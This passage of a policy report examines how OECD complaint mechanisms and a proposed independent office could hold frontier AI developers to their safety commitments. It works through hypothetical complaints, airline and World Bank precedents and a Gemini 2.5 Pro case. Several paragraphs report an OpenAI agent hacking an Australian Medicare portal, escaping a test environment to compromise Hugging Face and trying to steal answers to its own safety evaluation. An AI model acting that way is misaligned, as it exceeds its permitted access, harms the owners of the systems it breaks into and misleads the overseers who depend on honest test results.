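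In February 2026 the OECD explained how to apply this to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*. The guidance is for three groups of companies: suppliers of inputs such as data, computing power and capital; companies that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and companies that use AI in their business. A frontier developer belongs to the second group and may belong to the others as well. The guidance follows the six steps of due diligence, and the OECD's suggestions include several that bear directly on frontier models:

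1. Adopt policies. Set thresholds for how much risk is tolerable, and publish risk policies where appropriate.
2. Identify and assess harm. Start before deployment, and include theft of the model and misuse inside the company.
3. Stop, prevent or reduce harm. Attack the model to find weaknesses, secure its weights, and consider training a smaller model if a larger one might not be safe.
4. Track the results. Check whether the company keeps its own commitments, for instance through outside audits, and share information about incidents with governments and affected communities.
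5. Communicate. Publish how the company responds to serious incidents, what its evaluations involved and how it carries out voluntary commitments.
6. Provide remedy, or cooperate in it, when the company has caused or contributed to actual harm.

These suggestions overlap heavily with what developers promise in their safety frameworks, so a complainant can connect the two. But the OECD warns that the suggestions are practical examples, not an exhaustive checklist, and that not every example suits every situation. A developer that ignores one has therefore not automatically breached the Guidelines.

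In Step 6, the OECD mentions NCPs only once, in a list of state bodies that may be able to deliver remedy, alongside ombudspersons, inspectorates and national human rights institutions. It sets out no special procedure for AI complaints. The introduction is more useful to complainants, because there the OECD says it expects the guidance to help NCPs decide on alleged violations of the Guidelines.

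OECD Watch spent two years pressing for stronger OECD guidance on AI and was disappointed with the result. It objects that the guidance does not list the many ways AI can harm people and the environment, or address misuse of AI by repressive governments. It also thinks the OECD should have said openly that other AI standards are weak on remedy and on consulting the people affected. The OECD calls its approach "risk-agnostic" and says it wants the guidance to stay current. That aim is sensible in a fast-moving field, but a longer list of harms would have helped complainants show that a company should have foreseen a particular harm. OECD Watch still recommends citing the guidance in complaints.

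### Future and catastrophic harm

The Guidelines cover harm that has not happened yet. In the guidance's glossary, the OECD defines risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including impacts that may occur in the future. It also distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure or a failure to respect human rights, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Due diligence should cover both. However, step 6, which covers remedy, applies only to actual harm. A complainant could therefore ask an NCP to examine a dangerous release before anyone is hurt, but could not expect it to propose compensation.

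The Guidelines have no chapter on catastrophic harm, so a complainant would have to present it as a harm they already cover. The most natural choice is a threat to human rights, since a disaster that kills many people plainly violates their right to life. The guidance supports this approach a little. The OECD includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among its examples of high-risk uses, and it tells companies to judge severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be reversed. A developer should also be able to show that it is monitoring risks that are unlikely but very severe.

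The environment chapter contains a stronger rule. Where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, companies should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective precautions. This would suit arguments about frontier AI very well, but it would cover only AI catastrophes that damage the environment.

The Guidelines set no limit on acceptable risk, and the OECD suggests that companies set their own thresholds. An NCP could ask whether a developer had assessed the danger of biological weapons and had a credible way of setting priorities, but it would have no agreed standard for ruling that a 1% chance of disaster was too high. The OECD says it is important to stop development and deployment responsibly when "significant adverse impacts are imminent", but an outsider could rarely show that a catastrophe was imminent, and the developer would presumably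 deny it.

### A hypothetical complaint about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, hacked a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It was working on a health research task at the time, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026).

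OpenAI took months to disclose the breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called this "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that three other government systems may have been compromised. Albanese said the government did not believe "at this stage" that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*).

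As a hypothetical example, suppose an Australian digital rights charity files a complaint with AusNCP in January 2027. The charity alleges that OpenAI gave the agent internet access without adequate due diligence on the risk of hacking, and that it disclosed the breach too late. It asks OpenAI to explain what went wrong, commission an outside audit of its safeguards and promise to notify affected governments within a fixed number of days.

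A charity would be a better complainant than a Medicare patient. If the agent saw no personal information, a patient would struggle to show they were harmed, while a charity could rely on its mandate. Both the 2023 Guidelines and the AI guidance predate the breach, so the charity would not face the argument about older rules that complicated the cases against Heineken and Bonsucro.

The breach happened in Australia and OpenAI is based in the United States, so the two countries' NCPs would have to coordinate and choose a lead. The charity would want AusNCP, because the hacked system and the officials who dealt with the breach are in Australia. But headquarters countries now usually lead, and the US NCP could take over the complaint as it did the one about Facebook. AusNCP has also shown that it is willing to transfer a case, as it did to the Chilean NCP in March 2026. The US NCP probably has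 a slightly better than even chance of leading. The rest of this example assumes that AusNCP keeps the case, which is the better outcome for the charity.

At the initial assessment, an Independent Examiner would decide whether the complaint met six criteria, as one did when the AusNCP accepted a complaint about the mining company South32 (AusNCP 2026). The examiner's role matters more than usual here because the Australian government was the victim of the breach, and OpenAI could reasonably ask whether an Australian government office would be impartial.

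Most of the criteria should be easy to meet. OpenAI operates internationally, the agent was its own, and the prime minister has confirmed the breach. The AI guidance should carry some weight, since AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) calls it "the most comprehensive AI risk management guidance available".

Legal proceedings could be the main obstacle. The law firm Sparke Helmore's note *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* examines how Australian criminal and privacy law may apply when an AI system accesses data without permission. The examiner might wait for any police investigation or privacy case to end. Without one, the examiner would probably accept the claims about due diligence and disclosure. A separate claim that OpenAI had violated patients' privacy would probably fail unless new evidence emerged.

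The charity would start with more evidence than the Bahraini activists had against Gamma, because nobody disputes that the central event took place. Some of the official correspondence is also public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that show delays and worries in Canberra. These messages might also help OpenAI if they suggest that the government was responsible for part of the wait before the public found out.

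According to Sparke Helmore, OpenAI reported on 21 July 2026 that one of its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The charity would also cite this incident to support the claim that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate. If OpenAI already knew about the Medicare breach by then, it would also have to explain why it disclosed the Hugging Face incident but not the breach.

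OpenAI would still hold the most important records: the agent's logs, the tests it ran before giving the agent internet access, and any record of when staff first noticed the breach. AusNCP could not order OpenAI to produce them. It could ask other parts of the Australian government for the portal's logs, which might show what the agent did but not why OpenAI's safeguards failed to stop it.

Those records would also show how closely OpenAI was involved. If its own staff set the research task, OpenAI caused the breach. If a customer set it, the charity would have to argue that OpenAI contributed to the breach by supplying an agent without sufficient safeguards. The OECD uses similar reasoning in an example about a company that sells software for monitoring workers, but the intended use of that software was itself likely to cause harm. Health research is not likely to cause harm in itself,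 so the charity would need to show that hacking was a foreseeable result of giving the agent this kind of task.

Mediation, which AusNCP calls the dispute resolution phase, follows acceptance of a complaint, as AusNCP (2026) noted when it accepted one about the retailer Woolworths. OpenAI would have some reason to take part. The charity wants no money, and a notification deadline would be a small burden on the company and would improve its relations with the Australian government. But its lawyers might advise against discussing the breach while prosecution was possible. OpenAI might also prefer to settle the matter directly with the government and see no need to negotiate with a charity.

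The most likely outcome is a final statement without an agreement, in which AusNCP recommends better testing of agents and faster disclosure. An agreement on notification is possible, but most accepted complaints end without one. The case would end in March 2028 at the recommended pace, or in June 2029 at the average pace of 2025.

An NCP can put much less pressure on OpenAI than the Australian government can, so the charity's complaint would be most useful for getting answers in public. Both the company and the government have reasons to say little about a breach that embarrassed them, but the NCP would have to publish something about it.

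### A broken safety framework and no victim

The second hypothetical case is harder. A developer promises in its safety framework to test every new model for the ability to help make biological weapons. It releases one without the test, and a former employee reveals this. Nobody has misused the model, and later testing might well show that it was safe.

An NCP judges conduct against the Guidelines, not against a company's own promises, so the complainant would have to show that breaking the promise also breached the Guidelines. The obvious argument is that skipping the test was a failure of due diligence. The developer could reply that it had assessed the risk in another way and that its framework went further than the Guidelines require. Either reply could be right, since a company can break a very strict rule of its own and still do adequate due diligence.

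The lack of a victim need not prevent a complaint, because the OECD counts people who could be affected as stakeholders and an organisation can complain based on its mandate. But the lack of a victim does limit what the complainant can ask for. With nobody to compensate, a realistic request would be for the developer to run the missing test, publish the result and correct any false statements.

A developer's statements to customers that it follows its framework may be the best basis for the complaint. If the developer made them knowing that it had skipped a test, it may have misled those customers. It then matters much less whether the skipped test would have found anything. No NCP has decided such a case about AI, but the UK NCP has dealt with similar arguments about airlines.

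### The complaints about British Airways and Virgin Atlantic

Possible, a British climate charity, complained to the UK NCP about both airlines on 23 November 2023. It alleged that each had misled the public about its environmental performance, and listed more than 20 statements by each. In 2026 the UK NCP accepted parts of both complaints for further examination. These were initial assessments, so it did not decide whether either airline had misled anyone.

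| What Possible objected to | Airline | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New emissions targets with no mention that the company had missed its 2020 target | Virgin Atlantic | Accepted | The website and 2022 annual report did not address the old target |
| The claim of "a long history of managing and reducing our carbon emissions" | British Airways | Accepted | Data on its overall emissions cast doubt on the claim |
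| Claims about efficient aircraft | Both | Accepted in part | Growing demand outstripped efficiency gains (Virgin Atlantic); evidence of worse performance than other airlines (British Airways) |
| A net-zero plan that left out warming effects other than carbon dioxide | Virgin Atlantic | Accepted | Possible supplied enough evidence |
| Falling emissions with no mention of the pandemic | Virgin Atlantic | Rejected | Its annual reports had acknowledged the fall in demand |
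| Claims about carbon credits | British Airways | Rejected | It had withdrawn some wording, and its website explained the limits of credits |
| The term "sustainable aviation fuel" and related claims | Both | Rejected | Possible did not substantiate the allegations |

The charity had suffered no harm itself and did not name anyone who had. The NCP accepted that the charity's mandate to reduce carbon emissions gave it a sufficient interest. The NCP also treated issues as relevant if they involved an "actual or potential breach" of the Guidelines. Both points would help a safety organisation that complained that a developer had broken its own framework.

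Virgin Atlantic's missed target is the closest parallel to a developer's skipped test. The airline had published targets for 2026, 2030 and 2040 without mentioning the one it had missed. It argued that these publications gave a "snapshot" of its plans and did not need to mention an earlier target. The UK NCP considered the allegation substantiated enough to examine, because companies should report on their progress and avoid misleading omissions. A complainant could make the same allegation against a developer that published a new version of its framework without mentioning that it had broken the old one.

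Virgin Atlantic also said that its annual reports were for shareholders and finance professionals, not consumers, but the NCP still accepted the complaint about the omission from the company's 2022 report. A developer might similarly argue that it wrote its safety framework for governments and experts. This decision suggests the argument would not be enough to stop a complaint at the first stage.

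### How far the parallel goes

The environment chapter gave Possible an advantage that an AI complainant would lack, because the 2023 text says companies should tell the public about their progress against environmental targets. The nearest equivalent for AI safety is the OECD's suggestion that developers publish how they carry out voluntary commitments, but that suggestion has less authority because it is only a practical example in the guidance. An AI complainant would therefore have to rely more on the consumer chapter.

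That chapter is about information people need when choosing a product. Passengers may well choose an airline partly for its emissions, but few people choose a chatbot for how well its developer tested it for biological weapons risk. The argument would be stronger if the developer had advertised its safety testing or if business customers relied on that testing when buying access to the model.

The complainant would also need a specific claim to challenge, which the vaguer frameworks do not contain. If a developer said that it had completed all the tests in its framework before release, the NCP could check that claim against a former employee's evidence.

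Candour would be a good defence. The UK NCP rejected the allegation about the pandemic because Virgin Atlantic had acknowledged the fall in demand elsewhere. A developer that promptly admitted skipping a test, as Anthropic has done with some of its own lapses, would be hard to accuse of hiding it. That would remove the easier half of the complaint, though the developer might still have to answer for its due diligence.

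Which NCP handles the complaint would matter here too. The UK NCP wrote in the British Airways case that a party's unwillingness to engage should not be a reason to reject a complaint. If an airline declines mediation, the UK NCP will examine the issues and publish a finding. A developer would therefore gain less by refusing to talk if the UK NCP handled the complaint than if the US NCP did. If the misleading statements had reached British customers, the complainant could reasonably argue that the UK NCP should lead, but the US NCP could still claim the case.

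The greatest weakness of this route is its slowness. An initial assessment should take three months, but the UK NCP took almost 28 months to publish the one for the British Airways complaint and more than 29 for Virgin Atlantic. By then Virgin Atlantic had changed its website, and the NCP struggled to establish when some of the statements had been online. Anyone planning a complaint about an AI developer should therefore save dated copies of its framework and product pages before filing.

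## Designing a complaint channel for frontier AI commitments

A complaint office for frontier AI would have to work much faster than an NCP and see records that no NCP can demand. The most promising design is a small independent office that decides whether a developer kept a specific published promise. Security-cleared experts would read the confidential evidence, and the office would publish a finding within about ten weeks. Developers would have to agree beforehand to open their records, or the office would get little further than the UK NCP did with Gamma.

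### Proposals for outside review

Researchers have published several plans for checking safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) suggests that a company hire an outside reviewer to assess whether it follows its own framework. In the cheapest version, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and the company acknowledges only that a review took place. The most thorough version is an annual review that draws on staff interviews and technical records and ends in a public summary. Anthropic and G42 have both promised to commission compliance reviews.

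*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for private auditors to examine a company as a whole, including models it uses only internally. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body that would have government-approved standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), a self-published policy paper, instead favours an oversight body with legal authority, backed by fines and a requirement to obtain a licence before release.

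In these plans a company, an auditor or a regulator starts the check. The NCPs and the World Bank let an outsider start it. This helps when, for example, a former employee knows that the company skipped a test and the yearly review missed it. But auditors can find problems that no outsider knows enough to complain about. A complaint office would therefore work best alongside regular audits, and it could use the auditors' files as evidence.

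### The World Bank's accountability offices

The World Bank Group has offices that judge the institution against its own policies, which makes them a closer model for safety frameworks than NCPs. The Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO) hears complaints about projects backed by the group's investment insurer or by the International Finance Corporation (IFC), which invests in private companies. The Inspection Panel and the Dispute Resolution Service handle complaints about the World Bank's own projects (World Bank, *Draft Report for Public Consultation*, 2026).

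People whom a project harms, or may harm, can complain to the CAO. It normally decides within 15 working days whether a complaint is eligible, compared with three months for an NCP. The complainants and the IFC's client can then try to settle. If they don't both agree to try, the complaint goes to the CAO's compliance staff, who decide whether to investigate. An investigation examines whether the IFC broke its own policies and whether this led to harm. If the finding is adverse, IFC management must respond and, where applicable, draft an action plan for the IFC's Board. The CAO monitors whether the IFC carries out the approved plan.

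In June 2026 the group's boards merged the three offices into one, according to the World Bank (2026). The new office will investigate compliance, help resolve disputes and give advice, and it will report to the boards instead of management. It does not have a detailed policy yet. The Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank accountability mechanisms merger* (2026) reports that civil society groups remain worried about the new office's independence.

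Later that month, the Board gave them more reason to worry by overruling the CAO's finding that the IFC had broken its own policies through microfinance investments in Cambodia. The Bank Information Center's *Statement on the World Bank Group Board's Interference with Independent Accountability* (2026) reports that this freed the IFC from having to draw up an action plan, and that the CAO's head, Janine Ferretti, resigned in response. More than 100 organisations and experts objected, according to Accountability Counsel's *World Bank Board Destroys Trust in Its Accountability System* (2026).

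Both groups campaign for stronger accountability, and the Board may have had a reasonable concern about the CAO's remit. In July it suspended the CAO's other cases on consumer protection in microfinance until it had discussed the policy questions. But an institution that can narrow the remit after losing a case can escape almost any finding. An AI office should settle questions of scope when it accepts a complaint, and developers should not be able to overturn its conclusions.

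### The Bangladesh Accord

The Bangladesh Accord on factory safety was a legally binding contract. Clothing brands and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, signed it in 2013 after the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. The brands agreed to independent inspections of their suppliers' factories and to help make repairs affordable. A steering committee, chaired by the International Labour Organization and split equally between brands and unions, ruled on disputes first. Either side could then take the matter to binding arbitration and ask a national court to enforce the award.

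The unions used this clause in 2016 against two brands, which they accused of failing to get their suppliers to fix hazards on time. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered both cases. The arbitrators allowed them to proceed, and both brands, whose names were never made public, settled by January 2018. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for factory repairs.

These results came without a new law or a final award, so the prospect of an enforceable decision was probably enough to produce them. A similar contract could bind AI developers wherever they are based. But the cases took well over a year, which is too slow for a dispute about a model release. The companies also signed the Accord with unions, which had members in the factories and strong reasons to bring claims. Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent to these unions. Governments, large customers or a non-profit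 created for the purpose could sign instead, though governments may be reluctant to sue companies whose cooperation they want.

Arbitration would therefore suit the narrow job of forcing a developer to open its records as it had promised. The arbitrator would not need to judge whether a model is dangerous.

### Who should run the office

| Host | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| NCPs | They already take complaints in 52 countries | Most have few staff and little technical knowledge |
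| A national AI safety institute | It has technical experts and contacts at the developers | It depends on developers for access and may be a witness |
| The OECD secretariat | It already runs the Hiroshima reporting framework | OECD rules bar its Investment Committee from judging individual companies |
| The Frontier Model Forum | It knows the industry and could attach conditions to membership | Its members would be judging one another |
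| A new independent office | Governments and developers could design it for this task | It needs money, staff and developers' consent before it can start |

NCPs would be the cheapest choice because governments already pay for them, but they would need outside experts for almost every AI case. Their typical complaint has nothing to do with software, so it would make little sense to train staff at all 52 NCPs. Governments could instead let NCPs pass AI complaints to one specialist office and keep the cases in which someone wants compensation.

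The UK's AI Security Institute could probably start handling complaints soonest. However, it relies on developers' cooperation to test their models, and they could stop cooperating if it published a critical finding. If it had tested the model named in a complaint, its own test results could also be evidence in the case.

The Frontier Model Forum would have the same kind of leverage over its members as Bonsucro has over its own, with the same limits. The World Bank case shows what can happen when the institution under investigation makes the final decision.

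A new office is the best choice despite the cost of creating it. Governments could appoint its head for a single fixed term, and developers could pay a levy set several years ahead so that none of them could punish the office for a finding. Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards for auditors that would also work here, including disclosure of financial ties and a waiting period for people moving between auditing and the industry.

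The office wouldn't need to employ every expert. Homewood and colleagues compared six kinds of firm that could review a framework and found that each lacks something. The big accounting firms know how to check compliance but have little experience of frontier AI, while evaluation organisations such as METR know frontier AI but have little experience of checking compliance. A small permanent staff could hire both as needed, as long as the experts hadn't recently worked for the developer in question.

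### Who may complain

The office should accept complaints from anyone and screen them by their evidence. Allowing only injured people to complain would rule out most cases of broken safety promises, because a skipped test usually has no identifiable victim. Rival developers should also be able to complain. They have a commercial motive, but they may be the first to notice that a competitor has skipped a safety step, and the office can check their claims.

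Employees are the most valuable complainants, but they have the most to lose. Stelling and colleagues quote a promise in G42's framework to let staff report possible non-compliance anonymously, but those reports stay inside the company. An outside office should accept anonymous reports, as the EU's whistleblower tool does but NCPs do not. Homewood and colleagues point out that employees sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers, but may stay silent because they fear retaliation or breaking a confidentiality agreement. Developers would therefore have to promise in writing not to enforce such agreements against people who report to the office.

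The World Bank's Inspection Panel accepts complaints about projects the Board has not yet approved. The Bank Information Center's *Key Standards to Preserve* argues that this lets managers change a project before it does harm. An AI office could likewise accept complaints about unreleased models. Outsiders would rarely know enough to file one, but an employee who knew that a test was missing could report it while there was still time to run it.

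### Which promises to judge

The office could judge developers against the Guidelines, an international text such as the Seoul commitments, or each company's own framework. The Guidelines are too general to show whether a developer should have run a particular test. The Seoul commitments apply to every signatory but leave much to the companies' discretion. The company frameworks are the most specific, and developers would have little basis for objecting to rules they wrote themselves.

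The office should first apply the company's own framework and use the Seoul text where that framework has no relevant rule. Developers would have to deposit a dated copy of every version of their frameworks so that the office could apply the right one. However, a company with a weak framework could comply easily. Homewood and colleagues distinguish between checking whether a company follows its framework and checking whether the framework is good enough. The office should keep to the first question because it has no agreed standard for the second.

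Even specific promises need interpretation. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without certain safeguards. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as "high", and the group understood that rating to require safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model.

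A complaint office could have ruled on what the framework meant before anyone knew whom its interpretation would favor in the next dispute. It should read the text as a careful outsider would have on the release date, and give little weight to explanations the company published with the release. Otherwise a developer could write a vague rule and decide what it means after seeing the test results.

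It would be better to settle most of these questions in advance. When Wang and colleagues scored the White House promises, for example, they specified that ordinary good practice in cloud security did not count as protecting model weights. Homewood and colleagues suggest breaking each commitment into controls that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. A promise to keep a model's safety case (the company's argument that the model is safe) accurate after release might become a duty to name two people to monitor it and to meet after each release. Developers could agree a list of controls with the office when they join. The list would take staff time and might encourage box-ticking, so the office should still be able to consider evidence outside it.

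### Reading confidential evidence

To find out whether a test took place, an expert needs the test results, the internal documents approving the release and probably an interview with the people responsible, but not the model's weights. Developers would accept this access much more readily if it were limited to what the particular complaint requires.

Letting outside experts read sensitive files still carries some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach the bank Capital One's data. Experts should therefore read sensitive files on the developer's premises, with a log of everything they open. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the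 full text to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

The complainant would see only the redacted version and so could not challenge the evidence removed from it. This is unfair, but less unfair than what happened to the complainants against Gamma, who got no answer about Bahrain. The office could reduce the unfairness by letting the complainant suggest questions for the experts, and by having the experts explain in general terms what kinds of records they saw.

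If a developer refused access, the office could go to arbitration under the contract described above. Meanwhile it could treat a missing record as evidence against a company that should have kept one, as the UK NCP did with Bonsucro.

### Findings, consequences and follow-up

Every accepted complaint should end in a published finding, whether or not the parties have talked. The office also needs a stated standard of proof, which the UK NCP lacked in the Gamma case. "More likely than not" would be reasonable, since the office would not impose criminal penalties.

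The finding could be that the developer kept the promise, broke it, wrote it too vaguely for anyone to tell, or withheld the evidence needed to decide. A finding of vagueness would give companies a reason to write clearer frameworks. Homewood and colleagues similarly want reviewers to point out commitments that need more precise wording.

Publicity alone might be enough for a small lapse. If a developer fails to correct a serious breach, governments could count it against the developer's bids for public contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend adding audit requirements to public procurement, and governments could consider complaint findings in the same purchasing decisions. For a developer that sells a lot to governments, this would have more force than the Canadian penalty in the China Gold case.

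A developer could also promise not to release its next model until it has corrected a serious breach. Homewood and colleagues include such delays among their options. A delay would deal with the risk most directly, but it would be so expensive that few companies are likely to agree to it unless their competitors do.

The office should check what the developer has done at its next major release or after six months, whichever comes first. NCPs often skip this step because nothing compels them to do it. The CAO has a stronger duty to monitor, which an AI office should adopt. The office should also state which model and framework version each finding covers. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes.

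### Gemini 2.5 Pro as a test case

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how this could work. Google released the model to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. Critics said this broke promises the company had made at the White House and in Seoul, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). On 3 April, Gemini's head of product said Google considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development.

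Suppose that a campaign group had complained to the proposed office the next day:

| Date in 2025 | Step | What the office needs that NCPs lack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | The group files its complaint | Authority to judge AI promises directly |
| 11 April | The office accepts it | A one-week limit and staff who know the commitments |
| 25 April | Google answers and opens its test records | A contractual right to see evidence |
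| 23 May | Experts finish reading the records | Security-cleared specialists on call |
| 30 May | Both sides receive a draft | A way to share conclusions without sensitive details |
| 13 June | The office publishes its finding | A duty to decide every accepted complaint |
| By 13 December | The office checks for changes | A duty to follow up |

The complaint would have changed as Google disclosed more. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a safety report that did not mention outside testing. On 28 April it added that "third party external testers" had taken part, without naming them.

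The group would first claim that Google had not assessed the model's risks before releasing it. Google said it had tested the model internally beforehand. If the records confirmed this, the office should find no breach, because the Seoul commitment to assess risks sets no deadline for publishing the results. PauseAI argues only that Google violated the "spirit" of this commitment.

A stronger claim is that Google had not kept its Seoul promise to explain the role of outside testers. Google had not said whether any government had tested the model, even when journalists asked. The Seoul text sets no deadline, so Google could have argued that it still had time. But the model was already in public use, and the office would probably have found a breach unless Google gave an answer during the case.

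The office would also have had to decide whether an "experimental" release counts. It should count, since anyone could use the model for free and the label doesn't change the risks of misuse.

Without such an office, the question about government testing stayed open for months. On 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust. Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports the company's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including the AI Security Institute had checked its models, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". The institute later turned out not to have had access before the release. Both statements can be true if the institute tested the model afterwards, and an expert could have established this in one afternoon in May.

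An NCP that received the complaint on the same day would have had until July to decide whether to accept it. At the average pace of 2025, it would have published its final statement in September 2027.

A complaint about a complicated evaluation could take longer than the ten weeks in the timetable. The office could then publish an interim statement on the facts it had established. Ten weeks is also too slow to stop an imminent release, so a complaint about one would need a faster procedure in which the office checks only whether the promised test has taken place.

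### Objections

A serious problem is that a complaint office might give companies another reason to weaken or withdraw their promises, which they can already do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that competition erodes voluntary commitments anyway, since a company that relaxes its standards puts pressure on the others to follow. California's law limits the damage by requiring large developers to have a framework, but it doesn't require a demanding one. The office couldn't stop a company from promising less, but it could publish every change and say whether it weakened a promise.

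Published findings might also reveal dangerous details, such as how close a model came to helping someone make a biological weapon. The office can usually avoid this by reporting whether a test took place and leaving out what it measured. In the few cases where even that could help an attacker, the office should publish only its conclusion and send the reasons to a regulator.

Mediation does not suit many of these complaints. A former worker can accept money for unpaid wages, but a charity has no right to settle a risk that affects everyone. The office should offer mediation to people who have suffered a loss themselves and keep examining any wider breach even if they settle. It should not copy the CAO, which makes complainants choose between mediation and investigation at the start.

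Automated complaints could overwhelm a small office, and NCPs have already asked for help with AI-generated ones. A filing fee would discourage these but also deter individuals with a good case. A better rule would require each complaint to quote a promise, name the model and date, and give a specific reason to believe that the developer broke it. Staff could combine duplicates and use AI to sort complaints, but a person should take responsibility for each rejection.

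A harder objection is that law would do all this better. Regulators can compel evidence, impose fines and act quickly. On 4 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its agent had attacked Hugging Face, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) released a letter from several states to the company about the attack. According to the letter, the agent was trying to steal the answers to its own safety evaluation. A voluntary office could not match the pressure that a group of state attorneys general can apply.

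But law enforcement doesn't necessarily give the complainant an answer. When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law, the state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, according to Nolan. It may have had good reasons, since publicity can harm an investigation. California's law also applies only to some companies and mainly covers catastrophes, defined as causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A complaint office would be most useful for promises that no regulator enforces. Where a regulator is already investigating, the office should share its evidence and wait only if the regulator asks it to.

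The last objection is that a weak office would make companies look safer than they are. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviewers who depend on a client may be too positive and that vague commitments can turn a review into a formality. Stronger methods would not remove the problem entirely. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and do not consider the top two feasible yet. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level.

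The office should therefore never describe a model as safe. It should say which promise it checked and how much of the developer's account it could not verify. If developers refuse to open their records, governments would do better not to create the office. Complainants could still use the NCPs and the press, and nobody would mistake an unanswered complaint for a finding that the developer had done nothing wrong.

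### Where a channel could be attached

Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" offers the best current opening for a complaint channel. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Two of its four principles are that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and that developers report incidents quickly and are open about what they know. The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

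The principles do not specify who can ask the experts to check. Adding a sentence that gives outsiders that right and requires a public answer would turn an expert review into a complaint channel. The G20 also includes China, so the Compact could cover Chinese developers more directly than the Guidelines do. But a text acceptable to both the United States and China may contain very little about individual companies. Britain could still set up the office with a smaller group of countries and developers. It may not rush to do this through domestic law, because the government wants an international agreement first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026).

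OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman make a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would agree on thresholds and show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify who would check this or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

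A complaint office could fill part of that gap. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and a company that had paused would have a strong interest in reporting a competitor that had not. But outsiders could rarely tell when a secret model had passed a threshold. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and the developer would have to calculate it or give someone else access to the model. Limits of this kind would therefore need routine inspections, with complaints as a backup for employees and rivals who learn of a breach.

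In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* also called for common measurements and incident reporting. Common reporting rules would give a complaint office dated records to compare with a company's public statements.

Two or three developers could sign an Accord-style contract with an independent office without waiting for any of these negotiations, and let it hear complaints about their existing frameworks for a year. Anthropic and G42 are natural candidates because they have already accepted outside reviews. The trial would show whether experts can read the evidence safely and reach a finding in ten weeks, but because the participants would be willing, it would show little about how other companies would behave.
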